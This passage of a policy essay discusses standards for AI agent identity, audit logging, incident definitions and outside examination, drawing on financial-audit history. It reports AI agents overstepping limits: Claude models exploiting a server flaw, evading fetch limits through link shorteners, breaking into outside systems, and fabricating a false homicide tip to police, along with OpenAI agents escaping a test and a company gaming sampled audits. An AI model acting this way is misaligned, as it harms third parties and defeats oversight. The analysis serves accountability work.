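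Advice on token lifetimes or approval prompts belongs in voluntary guidance, because the right answer varies and will change. A two-minute token lifetime is sensible for a payment but too short for an agent that monitors a power station overnight. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens, at least seven months after the draft came out. They cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens in federal cloud systems (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). Agencies could write them into contracts with cloud providers, which would spread the practice well beyond government.

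Guidance is easy to ignore, though. A reader from the software company Atsign replied to NIST that people fall into these bad habits because nothing else gets an agent running as quickly, and that guidance won't fix this. NIST partly agrees, writing in its post that the secure path for consumers must also be the easy one. Most users will never read NIST's advice, so it may do the most good by persuading the makers of agent software to change the default settings.

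Other groups, often led by vendors, are also writing guidance. The industry-run Coalition for Secure AI published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March. *Securing the Agentic State* (St.Clair, 2026) credits nine people from a working group at ATARC, a non-profit that brings officials and technology companies together. One of the nine works for the government, and others work for identity companies such as Ping Identity, Yubico and ID.me. They know the subject, and nothing suggests that they slanted the text, but a federal agency that uses it as neutral buying advice should know who wrote it.

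Formal standards from ISO, IEC or the European committees should come later and cover less. Regulators and large buyers need a stable text to cite, and a committee could already agree that every agent should have its own identity, that its authority should trace back to a person or organisation, and that this authority should expire and be revocable. None of these requirements depends on a particular protocol, so the standard would still apply after a switch from OAuth to something better. A clause requiring a specific token format could be out of date before the enquiry vote.

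Even a short formal standard has drawbacks. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) points out that compliance is a heavier burden for smaller firms, and a start-up with three engineers can't spare one for an audit as easily as Microsoft can. Delaying a standard has drawbacks too, because buyers who need a text to cite will use whatever exists, including vendor guidance.

Intent belongs in research and testing for now. NIST could publish sets of tasks like Ana's, each with a clear account of what the person wanted, and measure how often agents stay within it and how often a separate checking program catches them when they don't. If a method kept working as attackers adapted to it, a standards body could write it into a standard. The risk is that companies will treat the lack of a standard as a reason to do nothing. Ana's bank could already show her the arrival date before it pays, and that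 one prompt would have caught the wrong flight.

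## Which process suits standards for auditing AI agents?

*Audit* can mean an audit trail, which records what an agent did and on whose authority, or an outside examination, in which someone independent checks whether a whole organisation does what it claims. A company can keep excellent logs that no outsider reads, or pass an examination even though its logs would be useless for investigating an accident. Engineers can write and test a log format, but the rules for examiners are mostly about competence, money and independence, which are harder to test.

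### What one log entry can show

Under NIST Special Publication 800-53, the agency's main catalogue of security controls, a log entry should show what type of event happened, when and where it happened, what caused it, how it ended and who or what was involved. An AI agent's entry also needs to show the permission the agent used, the person who granted it and the exact version of the model.

A bank might record the payment agent's purchase of Ana's $540 flight as follows. The values are invented. A *fingerprint* is a short code that a program computes from a text, so that any change to the text produces a different code.

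| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | 48,213, on 14 November 2026 at 09:32:07 UTC |
| Action and result | Pay $540 to the airline; accepted |
| Person | Ana |
| Acting agent | Payment agent, copy 412 |
| Source of the task | Booking agent, copy 2291 |
| Permission used | Token 88: pay $540 to this airline, valid until 09:34 |
| Original approval | Approval 17: one flight up to $600, signed on Ana's phone at 09:05 |
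| Model version | Exact version name, as the payment agent's operator reported it |
| Request | Fingerprint of the message asking for the payment |
| Previous entry | Fingerprint of entry 48,212 |

| Question | Can this entry answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who approved the spending, and how much? | Yes |
| Was this payment within the limit? | Yes |
| Had the agents already spent part of the $600? | No, the bank has to add up every entry under approval 17 |
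| Which model acted? | Only if the operator reported it truthfully |
| Did hidden text on a web page steer the booking agent? | No, that evidence is in the booking agent's own log, if its operator kept the pages |
| Did the flight suit Ana's plans? | No |
| Did the agents do anything else that day? | No |

The bank is well placed to write this entry because it saw the payment itself and has no reason to protect the agent. It can't see what happened before the request arrived, so an investigator would also need the operators' logs. Comparing the two sets of records would reveal any payment that appeared in only one of them. Accountants do something similar when they ask a client's bank to confirm a balance.

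According to the law firm Reed Smith, US interagency guidance on agents suggests merging the logs of several agents into one that people can read, and including reasoning traces and tool use. A reasoning trace is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It can give an investigator a lead, but it is weak evidence of why the model acted, because it may omit what led to the action. Operators should also keep the original logs, since a readable summary leaves things out.

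Many companies don't have the records to merge. Amazon Web Services (2026) lists records its customers lack, including logs of prompts and answers, the history of model versions and traces of agents' decisions. "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist," the company warns in its slides. Amazon sells storage and monitoring, so it gains when customers log more, but the warning is right.

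### Records that people can't quietly change or deny

In its February paper on agent identity, NIST asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable" way. It also asked about *non-repudiation*, which means nobody can later plausibly deny an action or an approval. The paper names six standards that NIST's project might use, but none defines a log format.

Cryptography can provide much of the proof that Ana approved. If Ana's phone signs her approval with a secret key that only the phone holds, the bank can check the signature but can't forge one. If the bank merely notes that Ana approved, she has to trust its note. A signature still doesn't prove that Ana read the screen, or that nobody else had her phone.

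To protect the order and content of entries, a program can link them in a chain. Each entry's fingerprint, *h*, covers both the entry itself, *e*, and the fingerprint before it:

*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, *e*<sub>*n*</sub>),

where *H* is the program that computes fingerprints. If someone at the bank changes entry 100, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. But the same person could recompute the whole chain in seconds. The bank therefore has to deposit its latest fingerprint with an outsider, say every hour. Anyone who then rewrites entries from before the last deposit will produce a chain that doesn't match it.

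This makes tampering with a log detectable but does not prevent it. It also does not help if the bank wrote a false entry or if nobody logged an action.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions its Claude models should not have taken on real websites. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

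Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a sensitive Philadelphia police form asking for information about an unsolved homicide. The model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but nothing ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description.

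The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police, whose notification email had gone to spam, called the delay unacceptable.

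A better log format would have changed little here, because Anthropic's record was good enough to find the tip once the company looked, and most of the delay was in looking. A better record would have helped the police, though. If their web form had received a credential identifying the sender as an agent, the site could have refused or labelled the tip.

In the link-shortening cases, a log that records only the address an agent requested would show the shortener's address but not the address of the page behind it. A good log format would require both.

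Anthropic had already learned how hard it is to search its own records. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's sessions) and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, and that the company noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts included a fourth break-in, from January.

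Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other case as serious. Human review of the flagged transcripts, at a minute each, would have taken more than 70 working years, so a company probably can't avoid using a model. But an accountant wouldn't accept a bookkeeper's check of his own books, so a standard could at least require a different company's model, or a person, to recheck a sample.

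The January incident is also relevant to how long companies should keep logs. The EU AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. A company that deleted its logs after exactly six months could have lost the evidence before it knew to look for it. Longer storage is worse for privacy, because an agent's log can contain its user's emails, travel plans and bank details.

### What counts as an incident

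As Anthropic (2026) and Microsoft told NIST, the federal definition of a security incident misses harm that an agent does with access it was given, because the definition centres on events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority". Anthropic's examples include three in which nobody attacked the agent and nothing broke. In the first, a user tells an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from one person, meaning only the emails that meet both conditions, and the agent deletes every email that meets either. In the second, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. In the third, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters that it may read.

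However, the second half of the definition, which NIST, NSA and CISA quote in their October practices, also covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. The calendar trick would be an incident at a company whose policy forbids it. Deleting the emails probably would not be, because the user had asked for a deletion in ambiguous terms. So the gap is narrower than Anthropic suggests, and a company can close part of it by writing a better policy.

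The October document's term "SI control incident" covers the rest of the gap more directly, but an investigator can't apply it without knowing what the agent had read. An action counts only if neither the operator nor an attacker instructed it, and the agencies treat an action that follows a prompt injection as instructed. The action must also be "significant" and break an "explicit or implicit" limit, so a false murder tip that went to spam might or might not count.

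The definition of an incident matters more once companies have to report incidents, because a reporting requirement works only as well as its definition. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible and had escaped from an internal test, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), which argues for stronger rules on sharing information. By October the White House was requiring AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

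Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, presents the October practices as advice on rogue agents. Parnes (2026) is almost certainly criticising the same practices in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece that says NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The complaint is partly fair, because the agencies wrote the ten practices mainly for organisations that train or test agents, although the practices do include coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for outsiders' reports. The Philadelphia police would find little there about what to do themselves. The agencies also tell developers to work with independent external auditors, which leaves open what those auditors would check.

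### What an outside examiner can check now

| Document | What someone checks | What it leaves open about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Whether a company has a working system for managing AI, with policies, risk assessments and named responsibilities | Whether a given agent behaves well |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Whether the bodies that certify companies to 42001 are competent and impartial | Whether their clients' agents are safe |
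| SOC 2 report | Whether a service company's controls meet criteria for security and, if it chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Anything outside the system the company chose to describe |
| NIST control overlays | Nothing yet, though an auditor could check a company against them | Who does the checking |

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Certified companies should decide when their AI systems keep event logs, at minimum while the systems are in use, but the standard doesn't prescribe what an entry must contain. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, a year and a half before the false tip. A company can have a sound system for managing AI and still leave a particular log unread for ten weeks, so the incident doesn't show that the certificate was undeserved.

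Accounting firms write SOC 2 reports under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year, which makes it much more useful. The examiner normally tests a sample, which suits routine controls but not rare mistakes. If a control fails once in 10,000 actions, an agent that takes a million actions a year would have about 100 failures, but an auditor who tests 60 of those actions has only about a 0.6% chance of catching one.

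NIST proposed its overlays in August 2025. Two of the five use cases in the concept paper concern agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together. An auditor could use these overlays to identify which controls to look for, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor SOC 2 specifies for agents.

Work on log formats is less advanced. ISO and IEC have been drafting a standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which the European committee wants to use for the AI Act. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose conventions many monitoring products share, has been drafting common field names for AI, covering the model, the agent and the tool it called. Those fields help an engineer find out why something is slow, but they don't by themselves link an action to Ana's approval.

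### When auditors wrote their own rules

Financial auditing is the best precedent for outside examination of AI agents because it has a long record and Congress changed who was in charge of it partway through.

The US accounting profession began writing formal auditing standards in 1939, after a scandal at the drug company McKesson & Robbins. The company had reported about $19 million of assets that didn't exist, and its auditors had never gone to look at the stock. The new rules required auditors to go beyond a client's own records by observing its inventory and confirming debts with the people who owed them.

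The accounting profession set its own auditing standards for more than 60 years. Large firms also reviewed each other's work, and no large firm ever failed a review. Deloitte passed Arthur Andersen's audit practice within weeks of the December 2001 bankruptcy of Enron, an Andersen client. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. In June 2002 WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted that it had hidden $3.8 billion of costs, a fraud its own internal auditors had found.

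A month later, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board writes auditing standards for public companies, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its standards and appoints its five members, exactly two of whom must be or have been certified accountants. Public companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, so no audit firm can threaten to stop paying.

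In 2003 the board adopted the profession's existing standards as interim ones, and some were still in force 20 years later. Much of the technical content came from the same accountants as before, but different people could now alter it and check that firms followed it.

### Did audits get better?

The answer is probably yes, though the evidence is not clear-cut. Corrections of published accounts peaked in 2006 and then fell, but this trend is hard to interpret because stricter auditors will find more errors at first.

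The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux made a better comparison in 2016. He studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom the board could not inspect because their countries refused access. Auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. This is good evidence that the prospect of inspection changes behaviour, but weaker evidence about who should write the standards, because both groups worked under the same ones.

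The board's inspectors still found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the figures were 26% and 20%. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An audit with too little evidence may also still reach the right conclusion.

Firms can also game inspections. Former board employees who had joined KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, and the firm's staff rechecked the work on those audits. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. An AI company that learned which transcripts an examiner would sample could do the same much faster.

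The researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors left the public-company market after the Act. Those that left had done worse work on average than those that stayed, so their departure was partly what Congress wanted, but it also left companies with fewer auditors to choose from.

### Who pays the auditor

The Act stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made them change the lead partner every five years, and gave the hiring decision to independent directors. But the company still pays its auditor and can replace it.

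Research on consulting fees gives mixed results. A 2002 study found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services manipulated earnings more. A 2003 study that measured manipulation differently found no consistent link.

The clearest evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors by lottery to a random half of a large group of factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and they knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then cut their pollution.

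The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to the payment alone. The auditors also measured something that another team could measure again a week later, which is often impossible with AI agents because the operator may have replaced the model. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence than any survey in which auditors say that fees don't affect them.

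ISO/IEC 42006 and the general rules it builds on require certification bodies to manage conflicts of interest and bar them from certifying a management system they recently helped to design. But the client still chooses the certifier, so a strict certifier may lose business to a lenient one.

### Who should write which rules

Log formats suit the IETF and OpenTelemetry for the same reason that token formats do. To test a format, several companies could each log their part of one purchase involving five agents. An outsider would then try to reconstruct who authorized it, while another team tried to delete an entry undetected. Certificate Transparency, a system of public, tamper-evident logs for the certificates that identify websites, is a good precedent. The IETF published the design in 2013, and Google's Chrome browser began requiring it for new certificates in 2018. It spread because browsers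 could refuse websites that didn't take part. Banks could refuse agents in the same way.

The objection is that engineers will decide the format of each field in an agent's records but not whether companies must fill it in. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to leave out the pages its agent read. Legislators or regulators therefore have to decide which records are compulsory, how long companies must keep them and who may see them, because these decisions require weighing the interests of injured people against users' privacy.

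NIST's overlays and public comment suit control requirements, such as reviewing high-risk actions within a day, because the right time limit depends on the task, as it does for token lifetimes. Incident reports would give NIST better evidence than most comments do. After the false tip, for example, it could ask how many developers would have noticed within a week. Companies may treat the list of controls as a box-ticking exercise, and a small firm can't staff a daily review. NIST could reduce both problems by tying each control to what an agent can do, so that an agent that only reads a calendar needs very few controls.

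Consensus committees are poorly suited to setting rules on auditors' independence. Audit firms and their clients would have the most reason to attend, and both benefit when the client chooses the auditor. The public has an interest in strict auditors, but each person has too little at stake to come to meetings. Such a committee can drift towards capture without anybody breaking a rule, and the profession's 60 years in charge suggest that good intentions aren't enough to prevent it. A public body should set these rules and be able to inspect the auditors' work.

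The case against creating a board like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for AI agents now is fairly strong. The PCAOB inherited decades of agreed practice from accountants, but there is no agreement yet on what a competent examination of an agent involves. The few people who could do one often need a developer's permission to see its models, and strict rules might drive some of them out of the field. A new board would also need an act of Congress, and Congress could later abolish it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the final law left that out.

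A government agency that buys AI agents could start such audits without Congress. It could write into its contracts that it will pick the examiner by lottery from an approved list, pay a fixed fee from a fund that all suppliers contribute to, and have a second examiner repeat some of the work. The examiners could use the methods practitioners already have, as the PCAOB did at first. Suppliers might object to showing their logs to someone they didn't choose, and a small agency would have little power to insist, though the Pentagon would have much more.
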